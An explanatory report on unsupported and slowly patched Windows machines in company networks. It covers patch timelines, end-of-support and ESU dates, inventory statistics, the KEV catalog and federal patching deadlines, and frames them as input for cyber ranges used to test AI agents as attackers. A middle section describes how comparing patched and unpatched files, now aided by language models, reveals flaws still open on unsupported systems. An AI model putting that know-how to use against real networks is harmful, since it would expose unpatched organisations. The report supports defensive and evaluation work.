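# Unsupported operating systems and slow patching in enterprise networks, and what they mean for tests of AI attackers

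## What makes a system unsupported, and how does a patch reach a machine?

An operating system is unsupported when its vendor no longer issues free security updates for it. The operating system is the software that runs a computer's other programs and controls what each may do, so a flaw in it can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Vendors keep finding such flaws for as long as people use a product, and they correct them with patches, which are replacement code that each machine has to install. The free patches stop after a date called end of support, but the machine keeps working. Windows 10 reached end of support on 14 October 2025.

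Slow patching is a different problem, in which the vendor has published a patch but the organisation has not installed it, sometimes for months. On both unsupported and slowly patched systems, an attacker can read about a flaw and find it still unfixed. The remedies differ, but figures on corporate networks often combine the two problems.

### The life of a patch

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software should forbid. On 10 November 2026 Microsoft released fixes for almost 1,100 of them at once, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). Of these, 535 let an attacker gain higher privileges on a machine, and nearly half of the 63 that Microsoft rated critical let an attacker run code remotely. One of the fixes closed CVE-2026-116928, a flaw in Windows Search that an attacker can reach through a Microsoft Exchange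 mail server without any user clicking anything. Otto's *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* (2026) reports that Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a vulnerability research programme, judged it worse than any of the nine flaws fixed in Exchange itself. Many events occur between the discovery of a flaw like this and its removal from the last machine, and people who measure patching times choose different events as the start and end.

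An outside researcher, an attacker or the vendor may find a flaw. Microsoft's *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026) describes a search of the company's own code in which several AI models debate each suspected flaw and a second stage removes the remaining false alarms before engineers see the findings. The date of discovery rarely becomes public, so few measurements start from that date.

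A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before a fix exists. The November release contained one known zero-day, CVE-2026-124194, in which a specially crafted message file makes Outlook connect to an attacker's server without the usual warning. The other flaws became n-days on release, meaning that they were disclosed and had a fix available. The time to exploit is the number of days from disclosure or patch to the first known attack, and it is negative for a zero-day. A public exploit is working attack code that anyone can obtain. Its presence or absence doesn't show whether attackers have used a flaw, because they can use private code for months, and a researcher can publish code that no attacker ever uses.

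Before a flaw is published, the vendor or another authorised body assigns it a CVE identifier, which anyone can use to look it up. Vendors often reserve these identifiers in advance, so the reservation date is a poor starting point for measuring patching delays. Chris Goettl of Ivanti, a company that sells patching tools, told Krebs on Security that about 95,000 vulnerabilities had received CVEs in 2026 by November, while 217 had been added to the KEV catalog, the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

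Release is the most predictable step. Microsoft publishes Windows security updates on the second Tuesday of each month, typically at 10 a.m. Pacific time, and adds out-of-band updates for urgent problems. Each update is cumulative, so a machine that has skipped three months can catch up with one installation, but until then it lacks all of the latest month's new fixes. Otto put the Windows share of the November release at 726 CVEs. Not all of them apply to every version, but each CVE on each machine counts as one vulnerability instance, so a single late update can still add hundreds of instances per machine.

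Some official deadlines also start when a patch is released. An Australian government rule, which Microsoft reproduces in its compliance advice, gives organisations 48 hours from a patch's release to install it on internet-facing servers and network devices if the vendor rates the flaw critical or a working exploit exists.

Administrators in an organisation then try the update on a few machines, because it can break a program that the business depends on, before offering it to larger groups in stages. In July 2026 Jeremy Chapman, a director at Microsoft 365, advised administrators to hold updates back for less than three days, set an installation deadline of zero or one day, and allow at most two days' grace, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft admits AI is exploiting Windows 11 bugs in hours* (2026). An organisation that followed this advice would have the fix working within about six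 days of release, at least on machines that are switched on and connected to its management system.

After an update is installed, Windows ordinarily runs the old code until the machine restarts, and administrators typically allow three to five days before they force a restart, according to Tulip (2026) in *Securing devices faster with hotpatch updates on by default*, a post on Microsoft's blog for administrators. Hotpatching removes that wait by changing the code of a running system. Microsoft made it the default in May 2026 for eligible machines under its update-management service. Four companies with 30,000 to 70,000 machines each reported reaching 90% compliance in half the previous time, but Microsoft picked these customers. Hotpatched machines still restart every January, April, July and October, according to Microsoft's *Windows Autopatch is enabling hotpatch updates by default*. They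 also had to restart in September 2026, when Microsoft paused hotpatching, according to Petri's *Microsoft Temporarily Pauses Reboot-Free Hotpatch Updates*.

The last event is closure, when a scan no longer finds the flaw. Suppose a November update is released on the 10th. A scanning tool first detects that a laptop is missing it on the 14th, the laptop installs it on the 18th and restarts on the 22nd, and the tool next checks on the 24th. Patch latency is then 8 days from release to installation, or 12 days if the clock runs until the restart, while the tool's log shows 10 days from detection to closure. All three figures are correct, so a reader who sees only one needs to know which it is. A closed flaw can also reopen if an organisation uninstalls a cumulative update because something broke, which is why Microsoft offers a way to reverse one faulty change and keep the rest.

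### End of support and paid extensions

Microsoft sets support dates for each version and edition of Windows, so a machine can run Windows 11 and still be out of support. Each annual version of Windows 11 gets 24 months of updates in the Home and Pro editions and 36 months in Enterprise and Education. According to Microsoft's *90-Day Reminder* (2026), Home and Pro machines on version 24H2 stopped receiving fixes on 13 October 2026, while Enterprise and Education machines continue to receive them until 12 October 2027.

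The October 2025 update was the last free one for Windows 10 version 22H2, the final release, according to Microsoft's *Windows 10 has reached end of support* (2025). Extended Security Updates (ESU), a time-limited programme, now provides fixes only for flaws rated critical or important, without new features or general technical support. ESU comes in a consumer and a business form, and published accounts often confuse their dates.

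Consumer ESU ends on 12 October 2027, under the terms in Microsoft's *Windows 10 Consumer Extended Security Updates (ESU)*. A home user can enrol by paying $30 once, redeeming reward points or syncing the PC's settings to a Microsoft account. *Microsoft Moved the Windows 10 Deadline in a Footnote* (Bissett, 2026) reports that Microsoft first announced a single year, to October 2026, and added the second on 25 June 2026 through an editor's note and a quiet edit to its ESU page. Bissett's own site, which tracks such dates, kept the old one on four pages for 76 days. The consumer date hardly matters for company networks, because Microsoft does not offer consumer enrolment to PCs that belong to a company domain or a device-management system.

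Businesses buy ESU by the year, for at most three years after end of support. Microsoft charges $61 per machine for the first year and doubles the price each year, to $122 and then $244. A company that enrols late must also pay for the years it missed, so first enrolling a machine in the second year costs $183. An answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, relaying the company's lifecycle FAQ, says the three years end on 13 October 2026, 12 October 2027 and 10 October 2028, though it still gives the old consumer date. According to Licensing School's *Windows 10 ESUs for consumers*, the June extension changed nothing for businesses. A company that bought only the first year has had no new fixes since October 2026.

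Microsoft also sells long-term editions of Windows, called LTSB and later LTSC, for machines that do one job for many years. Cash machines, shop tills, factory equipment and medical devices commonly run Windows IoT Enterprise, according to Lokeshwar (2025) in *Windows 10 EOS for Windows IoT Enterprise*. The long-term editions have their own support dates, which can differ widely even between editions with nearly identical names. Windows 10 Enterprise LTSC 2021 loses support on 12 January 2027, according to Microsoft's *Plan for Windows 10 Enterprise LTSC 2021 end of support* (2026). The edition for specialised devices, Windows 10 IoT Enterprise LTSC 2021, is supported for five more years, until 13 January 2032, according to Microsoft's lifecycle entry *Windows 10 IoT Enterprise LTSC 2021*. Windows Server 2016, which Microsoft lists together with the long-term edition of the same year, is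 also weeks from its end date.

| Windows version and edition | Free security updates end | Still supported in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 10 22H2 | 14 October 2025 | No |
| Windows 10 Enterprise LTSB 2016 | 13 October 2026 | No |
| Windows 11 24H2, Home and Pro | 13 October 2026 | No |
| Windows 10 Enterprise LTSC 2021 | 12 January 2027 | Yes |
| Windows Server 2016 | 12 January 2027 | Yes |
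| Windows 11 24H2, Enterprise and Education | 12 October 2027 | Yes |
| Windows 10 Enterprise LTSC 2019 | 9 January 2029 | Yes |
| Windows 10 IoT Enterprise LTSC 2021 | 13 January 2032 | Yes |

ESU is on sale for both of the 2016 products and for Enterprise LTSC 2021, or will be by the time they need it. But Lokeshwar stated in 2025 that the ordinary, non-LTSC release of Windows 10 IoT Enterprise 22H2 would not get ESU.

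### How comparing a patch with the old code reveals the flaw

Microsoft does not publish the source code of Windows, but anyone can obtain its program files from before and after an update. An analyst compares the two sets with a tool and studies the code that changed. If the new code checks the length of some input and the old code did not, the missing check is probably the flaw. The CVE entry narrows the search, since it usually identifies the component and the kind of harm. Once the analyst understands the flaw, building a working exploit still takes more work.

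Language models have made this work easier. Akamai, a network security company, built a tool that gives a model the differences between old and new program files and asks for the root cause of the flaw. Akamai's *Patch Wednesday* reports that models had struggled with closed-source programs and that the comparison appeared to supply the missing context, as the researchers had expected. Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026) warns customers that AI lets people study patches faster. Childs takes the scarcity of zero-days in the November release as a sign that attackers are turning to patches, reasoning that AI is better at reversing a patch than at finding new flaws in closed-source software. One month's count is weak evidence for that, since it includes only the attacks that someone had noticed by release day.

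Successive versions of Windows share a great deal of code, so comparing the files before and after a Windows 11 fix can reveal a flaw that an older, unsupported version still has and will keep. Some flaws do not carry over because they are in code that Microsoft wrote later. ESU fixes provide a more direct comparison, because Microsoft writes them for Windows 10 itself and a Windows 10 PC outside the programme still runs the code they replace. Anyone can get the corrected files by enrolling a home PC. On 8 September 2026, as Bissett notes, Microsoft fixed two Windows flaws that attackers were already using, and Windows 10 PCs without ESU received neither fix.

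### Four states of a machine

Whether a machine is supported and whether it is patched are separate questions, so a machine can be in one of four states. The examples describe machines in early December 2026.

| State | Example | New fixes from Microsoft? | Latest fixes in place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported and patched | A Windows 11 Enterprise 25H2 laptop that restarted after the November update | Yes, free | Yes |
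| Supported but behind on patches | A Windows Server 2016 file server last updated in August | Yes, free until 12 January 2027 | No, three months missing |
| Out of support but covered by ESU | A Windows 10 22H2 office PC with a second-year business licence and the November update | Yes, paid | Yes |
| Out of support with no fixes | A Windows 10 Enterprise 21H2 PC, whose updates ended in June 2024 | No | None to install |

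The 21H2 machine cannot join ESU until its owner upgrades it to 22H2, the only version the programme accepts. An ESU licence only makes updates available, so a licensed machine can still fall months behind in installing them.

An inventory that records only "Windows 10" gives the same label to a patched LTSC 2021 machine, a neglected one, an office PC with ESU and the same PC without it. A count of Windows 10 machines is therefore an upper limit on how many of them lack fixes. These support and patch states also don't rank machines by danger on a given day. A Windows 11 24H2 Pro laptop that took its final update in October 2026 lacks only the November fixes a month later, fewer than the neglected but supported server in the table lacks. The server's owner can install the missing fixes in one evening, but the laptop will lack more every month until someone moves it to a newer version.

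Patch state matters in the same way when researchers test an AI agent as an attacker. They usually run the test on a cyber range, an emulated computer network, and the range's builders choose the patch state of each machine. If every machine is fully patched, public exploits for known Windows flaws will mostly fail, and the agent has to find a password, a configuration mistake or an unpublished flaw. If some machines are behind on patches or unsupported, a known exploit may be enough for the same step, so one agent can score quite differently on two otherwise similar networks.

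## How many machines in organisations run unsupported Windows?

In July 2026, nine months after Microsoft stopped free updates for Windows 10, about one in six company PCs still ran it. *Windows 10 Holdouts Carry Three Times the Risk of Windows 11* (Libeer, 2026) reports that Windows 10 was on 16.9% of Windows clients (machines with a desktop rather than a server edition of Windows) and Windows 11 was on 78.8% of Windows devices. The data come from Lansweeper, which sells software that lists the machines on a company's network, and cover a subset of the millions of machines it tracks at tens of thousands of customer sites. Most of the Windows 10 machines were probably receiving no security fixes, although some coverage of the same data implies that nearly all of them were receiving none.

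An inventory counts machines however they are used, so it suits the question better than most other methods. Its weak point is the sample, because companies that pay for a tool to track their PCs probably replace old ones sooner than companies that keep no list. If so, the true share of unsupported machines is higher. Lansweeper also profits when customers worry about old machines, which is a reason to check its wording against its numbers.

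Windows 10's share of the Windows market has fallen fast. In Lansweeper's data, it was 81% in September 2023 and 68% about a year later, according to IT Brew's *Over two-thirds of enterprises are still using Windows 10* (2024). *Are You Prepared for Windows 10 End of Life?* (Dochy, 2025) gives 59.79% for January 2025 and 39.9% for that September, a month before support ended. Libeer puts the share in the low to mid 40s when support ended, which would mean it rose in the final month. But the two figures probably come from different samples, so a difference of a few points between Lansweeper's posts is weak evidence of any real change.

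In Libeer's post, Windows 10's share fell from about 18.6% in June to 16.9% by mid-July, after an average fall of about three points a month since October. Migration has slowed, but Libeer overstates this by writing that it has slowed to a crawl. Four months later, the Dutch trade article *Een jaar na einde support Windows 10* (2026) still relied on the July inventory, and the only autumn figures it adds come from web traffic.

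### Differences by size and sector

Smaller companies are further behind. According to Libeer, Windows 10 runs on 21.4% of the Windows machines in small and medium-sized businesses and 16.6% of those in large enterprises. The overall figure is 16.9%, so most of the machines in the data must belong to large enterprises. If the data covered only these two groups, small and medium-sized businesses would account for about 6% of the machines. In a population where smaller businesses owned half of all PCs, the same rates would give an overall share of 19%.

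| Group | Share of Windows machines on Windows 10, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Healthcare and pharmaceuticals | 23.0% |
| Consumer and retail | 22.7% |
| Small and medium-sized businesses, all sectors | 21.4% |
| Manufacturing | 18.0% |
| Large enterprises, all sectors | 16.6% |
| Technology, telecoms and logistics | about 11–12% |

Old hardware explains little of this, since only 2.8% of the remaining Windows 10 devices fall short of Windows 11's requirements.

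News reports have misreported several of these numbers. Computer Weekly's *A fifth of PC devices still on Windows 10* gives the overall share of machines on Windows 10 as "almost 22%", perhaps because the writer counted every machine without Windows 11 as a Windows 10 machine. The article also says that 23% of the organisations still on Windows 10 are in healthcare, but Lansweeper's figure is the share of healthcare machines that run Windows 10. It reports the figure for the "consumer and retail" sector, which consists of businesses, as 23% of consumers.

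runZero, which sells a tool that finds devices by scanning networks, measured the share of systems past end of life in November 2025. Its *Winpocalypse* (2025) reports that the share on the average network rose from 5.00% to 15.37% once Windows 10 lost support. The share was 39.88% in healthcare but stayed near 5% in transport and warehousing. This supports Lansweeper's ordering of the sectors, which also has healthcare at the top and logistics near the bottom. The levels aren't directly comparable, because runZero's figures include devices other than Windows PCs and are averaged over networks, so a small network can count as much as a large one.

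These shares don't show how evenly the old machines are spread across companies. Suppose 100 companies have 100 PCs each, and 17% of all the PCs run Windows 10. Every company might have 17 Windows 10 PCs, or 17 companies might run Windows 10 on every PC and the other 83 on none. An intruder would find an old machine on every network in the first case, but on only 17 of the 100 networks in the second. The differences between sectors suggest some clustering, but the 23% figure for hospitals is still an average over many hospitals.

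### How many Windows 10 machines still receive fixes

Lansweeper also checked how many Windows 10 machines had installed Extended Security Updates (ESU). Its figure of 14% has been reported both as a share of all PCs and as a share of Windows 10 machines. Windows Latest (2026) treats it as a share of all PCs and subtracts it from the roughly 17% that run Windows 10, estimating that about 2% of PCs run Windows 10 without fixes. Using the exact Windows 10 share of 16.9% gives 2.9%. Slashdot's *Windows 10 Still Being Used, Often Unpatched and Insecure*, which summarises a report in The Register, gives the figure as 14% of Windows 10 assets. In that case, 2.4% of all clients run Windows 10 with ESU fixes and 14.5% run it without them.

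The Register's version is very probably right. Its reporter spoke to Lansweeper, and the article states what the 14% is a share of. Windows Latest got its 2% by a subtraction that is valid only if both percentages have the same base. The Dutch article also treats the figure as a share of Windows 10 devices, though it may have taken this from the same source. Low uptake of ESU is also plausible, since companies generally have to buy the more expensive business version.

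Lansweeper's count of open flaws also suggests that ESU covers 14% of Windows 10 machines, rather than 14 out of every 16.9. The average Windows 10 device had 1,903 open CVEs in July, against 652 on Windows 11, and Lansweeper told The Register that the Windows 10 average includes machines with ESU patches. Suppose a machine with ESU has about as many open CVEs as a Windows 11 machine. If ESU covered 14 out of every 16.9 Windows 10 machines, the rest would have to average about 7,900 open CVEs to bring the overall average up to 1,903. If ESU covers 14%, the rest have to average only about 2,100, which is far easier to believe. This check assumes that Lansweeper's tool recognises ESU fixes.

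The 14% refers to machines that have applied the patches, a stricter test than holding a licence. Microsoft explains that its preparation package for ESU does not enrol the machine, so a company can install the package and still receive no patches. An inventory that counted licences or installations of this package would overstate the number of protected machines.

Some Windows 10 machines don't need ESU because they run a long-term edition that is still supported. Libeer mentions these editions but doesn't say how many of the machines in the 16.9% run them. In 2024, Lansweeper's data showed that 3.5% of enterprises used them, according to IT Brew. That figure is a share of enterprises, not machines, so it allows only a rough check. If as many as 3.5% of all clients ran a supported long-term edition in July 2026, about 11% of clients would still have been on Windows 10 with no fixes.

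### Whether 18.7% counts protected machines as unsupported

Libeer reports that 18.7% of Windows devices run an end-of-life version, counting Windows 7, 8.1 and XP as well as Windows 10. Libeer does not explain how machines with ESU are treated, but the total very likely includes them, because subtracting all Windows 10 machines leaves 1.8%, which matches the Dutch article's figure for the older versions. In September 2025 Dochy put all older versions together at about 1% of installations and slowly declining.

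Lansweeper's 18.7% almost certainly includes Windows 10 machines that were still receiving paid fixes (ESU), and probably the long-term editions too. Without the ESU machines, the share of devices on older versions would have to be too high to be credible. It would be about 4.2%, four times the share ten months earlier, or nearly 16% with Windows Latest's reading of the 14%.

A fairer estimate is that roughly 13% to 16% of company clients received no fixes in July 2026. This adds the 1.8% on older versions to the 11% to 14.5% on unprotected Windows 10. Companies have since continued to replace Windows 10, which lowers the share, but machines with only a first-year ESU licence stopped receiving fixes in October, which raises it.

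Libeer also reports that adding devices whose operating system would lose support within six months raises the total from 18.7% to 40.9%. Most of the extra 22 points probably comes from Windows 11 24H2, whose Home and Pro editions lost support on 13 October 2026. Moving those PCs to a newer Windows 11 version is a routine annual upgrade, free and usually delivered through the ordinary update system, so the figure does not mean that two in five company machines are now stuck without fixes. The post links the increase to the end of consumer ESU on 12 October 2027, but that date was 15 months away and hardly matters for company machines.

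### Known flaws on each machine

Lansweeper's averages allow a rough comparison of what an attacker would find on the two systems. Of the 1,903 open CVEs on the average Windows 10 device, 66.6% rate as high or critical, and 2.4% are flaws that attackers have already used somewhere. Libeer adds that this last rate is about 1.7 times the rate on Windows 11. The calculation for one device is then:

- Windows 10: 1,903 × 2.4% ≈ 46 exploited flaws
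- Windows 11: 652 × (2.4% ÷ 1.7) ≈ 9 exploited flaws

The average Windows 10 device has five times as many exploited vulnerabilities as the average Windows 11 device, but most companies have far more Windows 11 machines. With Lansweeper's average mix, a company with 1,000 Windows PCs would have 169 on Windows 10 and 788 on Windows 11. Counting each vulnerability once for every machine it affects, the Windows 10 machines would have about 7,700 exploited vulnerabilities and the Windows 11 machines about 7,300. By these numbers, almost half of the company's known exposure is on machines that Microsoft still supports, and the company could remove it by installing updates.

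In this calculation, "rate" means the share of a machine's open CVEs that are exploited, which is the natural reading. If Libeer instead meant the number of exploited flaws per device, a Windows 11 machine would have about 27, and supported machines would account for nearly three-quarters of the company's total.

An average also doesn't show how the flaws are distributed across machines. If eight PCs have 500 open CVEs each and two neglected ones have 7,500 each, the average is 1,900, although no PC has close to that number. An attacker who gets into a typical PC would find fewer flaws than the average, while one who can choose among many PCs would find more by picking a neglected one.

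A larger doubt is how a tool determines that a machine has a flaw. Libeer does not describe Lansweeper's method. Many inventory tools look up which CVEs apply to the installed software version, without testing whether the flaw is there. This produces errors in several ways.

The version name alone doesn't show whether a machine is fully patched. A Windows 10 22H2 PC with the latest ESU fixes has the same version name as one that has missed every update since October 2025, and only the full build number distinguishes them. The patched machine reached build 19045.7548 in July 2026, according to Microsoft's *July 14, 2026—KB5099539 (OS Builds 19045.7548 and 19044.7548)* (2026). A tool that ignores the digits after the point lists the same open flaws for both machines.

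Editions cause similar trouble. The same update took Windows 10 Enterprise LTSC 2021, which is still supported, to build 19044.7548. Build numbers for the ordinary 21H2 release, which no longer gets updates, also begin with 19044, so a tool that reads only those five digits cannot tell a supported machine from an unsupported one. Windows 11 also reports its version to programs as 10.0, as a commenter on Slashdot points out, so a careless lookup can mistake it for Windows 10.

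Errors of this kind mostly inflate the count for Windows 10. Other errors affect both systems. For example, a tool may list a flaw in a Windows feature that the company has switched off, where no attacker can reach it. Version matching can also miss flaws. Microsoft's security notices generally cover only products that still receive fixes, so a new flaw in old shared code may never be listed for Windows 7 or 8.1, even if those systems have it. As a result, a very old machine can have fewer listed flaws than a somewhat newer one.

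The Windows 11 figure is also questionable. Windows updates are cumulative, so a fully updated machine should have few open flaws. An average of 652 means that many Windows 11 machines were behind on updates, that the count includes flaws in other programs such as browsers, or that the matching was poor. The ratio between the two systems is probably more reliable than either number, but only to the extent that the errors are similar on both, and the build-number problem mainly affects Windows 10.

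An attacker also has to reach the machine. WinFuture's *Windows 10 noch auf jedem sechsten PC* (2026) reports that some companies keep old systems on isolated networks and accept the remaining risk. But according to *Een jaar na einde support Windows 10*, PCs that customers describe as offline often do have an internet connection.

### What other counts measure

The best-known alternative comes from StatCounter, a web analytics company that records which version of Windows website visitors use. It put Windows 10 at 27.77% of Windows desktops worldwide in September 2026 and Windows 11 at 71.50%, according to WinFuture's *Windows 10 fällt auf historisches Tief* (2026). In Germany the Windows 10 share was 19.53%. StatCounter measures traffic, so a PC used for browsing all day counts for more than one that runs a till. It also combines home and office PCs, and many home users have had little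 reason to upgrade because ESU costs them little or nothing.

StatCounter's monthly changes are often too large to be real. In February 2026, Windows 11 gained 10.36 points and Windows 10 lost 9.50, falling to 26.27%, according to Windows Report's *Windows 11 Market Share Explodes to 72.78% in February 2026* (2026). The September figures imply that Windows 10 was back at about 30% in August. If these figures were right, Windows 10 gained almost four points in six months, long after its free updates ended. In Germany, Windows 7 dropped from 1.89% to 0.27% in September alone, but users there are unlikely to have retired six out of every seven Windows 7 machines in a month. WinFuture considers the worldwide fall of Windows 10 in September more reliable than some earlier swings, because it appeared in every region at once.

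Other companies count their own users' machines. When Windows 10 support ended in October 2025, SecurityWeek's *Windows 10 Still on Over 40% of Devices* (2025) collected several such figures. TeamViewer, which sells remote-support software, analysed 250 million support connections and found Windows 10 on more than 40% of the machines. Kaspersky, a security company, found it on 53% of its customers' machines and on nearly 60% of the corporate ones. According to Windows Latest, HP's finance chief told investors in May 2026 that roughly 30% of the company's installed base still ran Windows 10.

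| Reported in | Date of count | What the figure covers | Windows 10 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dochy | September 2025 | Client machines of Lansweeper's business customers | 39.9% |
| SecurityWeek (StatCounter) | September 2025 | Desktop web traffic, homes and offices | just over 40% |
| SecurityWeek (TeamViewer) | autumn 2025 | Machines that received remote support | more than 40% |
| SecurityWeek (Kaspersky) | autumn 2025 | Kaspersky's corporate customers | nearly 60% |
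| Windows Latest (HP) | May 2026 | HP PCs in use | roughly 30% |
| Libeer | July 2026 | Client machines of Lansweeper's customers | 16.9% |
| WinFuture (StatCounter) | September 2026 | Desktop web traffic, homes and offices | 27.77% |

Lansweeper and Kaspersky both counted corporate machines at about the same time, but their figures differed by 20 points. Their customers may differ in country and size, and nobody has a random sample of company PCs to show which figure is more accurate. Lansweeper's 16.9% may therefore be well below the share in companies that would never buy its product. Lansweeper and StatCounter agreed on about 40% in September 2025 but differed by about 11 points a year later. This is consistent with companies upgrading faster than households, though StatCounter's figure has shifted by almost as much in a single month.

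Surveys rely on organisations' own answers and usually count organisations instead of machines. Libeer cites research by the analyst firm Omdia showing that roughly two-thirds of enterprises had completed their move to Windows 11 by the deadline, but a company with 50 forgotten PCs could easily have answered that it was finished.

Audits by bodies such as the UK National Audit Office and the US Government Accountability Office count legacy systems, and one system may be a single program or a service that runs on hundreds of servers. "Legacy" also includes technology that still gets fixes but is costly or difficult to maintain, so the totals can't be converted into a percentage of Windows machines. Auditors can demand records that a vendor never sees, so their audits are valuable for finding dangerous systems in a particular department.

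### Older versions and servers

Windows 7, 8.1 and XP have almost disappeared from offices. They make up 1.8% of the machines in Lansweeper's July data, and Windows 7, 8, 8.1 and XP together make up 0.7% of StatCounter's September traffic. Web traffic data is bound to miss many of these machines, because old versions still run on equipment that nobody uses for browsing. One cinema owner, commenting on Slashdot, describes a projector that runs Windows XP and is controlled by a Windows 10 computer.

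The share is much higher in factories. In a 2026 survey by TXOne, which sells security products for industrial equipment, six in ten European operators said legacy versions of Windows made up at least half of their operational technology, the computers that control machinery. Libeer, who cites the survey, adds that 43% of the organisations had a security incident on those systems in the past year. TXOne's customers are the people most likely to worry about such machines, and "legacy" may include long-term editions that still get updates. Even so, a company-wide figure of 1.8% can be correct while one plant on the same network runs mostly on old systems.

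Servers matter more to an intruder than any of these PCs. A file server holds a whole department's work, and control of a domain controller, the server that checks everyone's password, can give an intruder access to nearly every machine in the company. But the main counts don't show how many servers run unsupported Windows. Lansweeper's 16.9% covers only clients, Libeer gives no separate server figure, and runZero's 15.37% combines servers with other devices. The client share is a poor substitute because companies replace servers on a different schedule and Microsoft supports most server releases for about ten years.

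Servers running Windows Server 2016 are the next large group to lose free updates, on 12 January 2027. Lansweeper's 40.9% may already include some of them, because that date was just under six months after the July post. The published shares roughly indicate how many desktop PCs should be out of support in a test network meant to resemble a real company's, but there is no comparable figure for servers.

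## What do catalogs of exploited vulnerabilities record, and what deadlines do they set?

The estimate of about 46 exploited flaws on the average Windows 10 machine depends on records of which flaws attackers use. The best-known record is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has published since November 2021. It held 1,814 CVEs in early December 2026, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*. US civilian federal agencies must fix these flaws by set deadlines. The rule doesn't bind private companies, but insurers and large customers now ask them about KEV deadlines, according to Compliance Hub (2026), a site about security regulation.

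### How a flaw enters the catalog

CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for listing a flaw in the agency's catalog. The flaw must have a CVE identifier, there must be reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and organisations must have a clear way to deal with it. The remedy is usually a patch, but CISA also accepts removing the product from the network, so a flaw in software that no longer gets fixes can still qualify.

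CISA counts a vulnerability as exploited if an attacker has run attack code against a target, even if the target turned out not to be vulnerable or was a honeypot, a decoy machine that defenders set up to attract intruders. Scanning for vulnerable machines does not count, and neither does a researcher's demonstration code. A listing therefore shows that someone tried to use the flaw, but not necessarily that the attempt worked.

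Most of the evidence of exploitation comes directly from security companies, researchers and partner governments, according to the questions and answers in CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 directive that created the catalog. CISA staff meet whoever reports an attack to review the evidence. They also search public reports every day, buy threat data, and add flaws that they find while helping victims. They trust a vendor's security notice but trace a news report to its source. If the evidence is doubtful, they leave the flaw off the list until better evidence appears. This limits false entries, but it also means that the catalog omits some flaws that CISA knows have been reported as exploited.

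Each entry in CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* gives the vendor, the product, the CVE, a short description and usually the type of programming error. It also gives the date of listing, the required action, a due date, and whether ransomware groups are known to use the flaw. An entry has no field for how many machines have the flaw, how often attackers use it, when they first used it, or whether a public exploit exists. Someone building a realistic test network can learn from the catalog which flaws attackers have tried to exploit, but needs other data to decide how many machines should have them.

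### Growth of the catalog and delays in listing

In February 2026 the catalog's 1,517 entries were about 0.5% of the 315,354 CVEs published by then. CISA has been adding flaws faster, at about 20 a month in 2025, 25 a month in early 2026 and 32 a month since May. It added 245 in 2025 and ended the year with 1,484, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries* (2026). The total on 10 May 2026 was 1,590, of which 370 were in Microsoft products, according to drewcam's tracking page, *Vulnerabilities & Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026).

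Chris Goettl counted 217 additions by November, while the totals imply about 330 between the end of 2025 and early December. Goettl was probably counting only flaws with a 2026 CVE number. Many of the additions are older flaws, and some are very old.

In *The KEV gap*, Kjoelen, security chief of the security company Barracuda, measured the delay from a CVE's publication to its listing for the 740 flaws CISA had added since the start of 2023. For the 608 flaws published in 2022 or later, the median delay was 9 days, and CISA listed 48% within a week. The other 132 were typically about five and a half years old when CISA listed them.

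For the newer flaws, the median rose from 6 days in 2023 to 9 in 2024, 12 in 2025 and 14 so far in 2026. Part of this rise probably comes from how Kjoelen defines the newer group. It always starts in January 2022, so its oldest flaws were at most two years old in 2023 but could be more than four years old in 2026. As the group aged, the median would tend to rise even if CISA reacted to evidence just as quickly.

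The delay also includes time before attacks began. Citrix fixed CVE-2026-8452, a flaw in its NetScaler network appliances, on 30 June 2026. Researchers published attack code on 14 August and attacks began soon afterwards, according to Compliance Hub. CISA listed the flaw on 26 August. The delay was 57 days by Kjoelen's measure, but the listing came at most 12 days after the first reported attacks. An organisation that waited for the listing before patching was still open to attack during that time.

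On the same August day, CISA listed two flaws from 2015 in Red Hat's version of Linux. In May it had listed CVE-2008-4250, the Windows flaw that the Conficker worm used, more than 17 years after the flaw was published. CISA says that a listing does not mean it is seeing attacks at the time, and that a reliable report can qualify a flaw of any age. Conficker infected millions of machines from late 2008, so CISA had grounds to list the flaw from the catalog's first day. CISA's rules therefore don't support Kjoelen's interpretation of such delays as the time until attackers came back to a flaw, or Compliance Hub's claim that someone successfully attacked each of the old August flaws in 2026.

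CISA says it adds old flaws because it does not assume organisations have patched or retired their old products. The share of company PCs still running Windows 10 without fixes suggests this caution is sensible.

### From the 2021 deadlines to the 2026 directive

A binding operational directive (BOD) is an order that civilian federal agencies must follow. BOD 22-01 gave them two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE identifier dated from before 2021. For example, on 3 November 2021 CISA listed two flaws in vCenter Server, VMware's tool for managing virtual machines. Agencies had until 17 November to fix CVE-2021-22005 and until 3 May 2022 to fix CVE-2020-3952. CISA could shorten a deadline if the risk was grave, and it granted no waivers. Agencies had to disconnect or isolate any machine they could not patch.

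CISA replaced this system on 10 June 2026 with BOD 26-04, which also ended a 2019 directive on internet-facing systems. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) gives as one reason attackers' use of AI, which may shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, says agencies must meet the new deadlines from 7 December 2026. It will impose matching rules on cloud providers from the same day, and will withdraw approval from any that still don't comply after 7 March 2027.

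The new deadline for each flaw on each machine depends on four yes-or-no questions:

- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Is the machine publicly exposed, meaning that untrusted people can reach it over a public network?
- Can attackers reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to exploiting them?
- Does the attack give total control of the vulnerable software, or reveal all the information on the system?

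Agencies have to answer the exposure question themselves. If they don't know whether a machine is exposed, it counts as exposed, according to Automox, which sells patching tools. CISA says it publishes answers to the other three questions for every CVE. But Garrity reports in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that only 45.8% of CVEs had CISA's answers on automation and control when the directive came out. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data that fills this gap.

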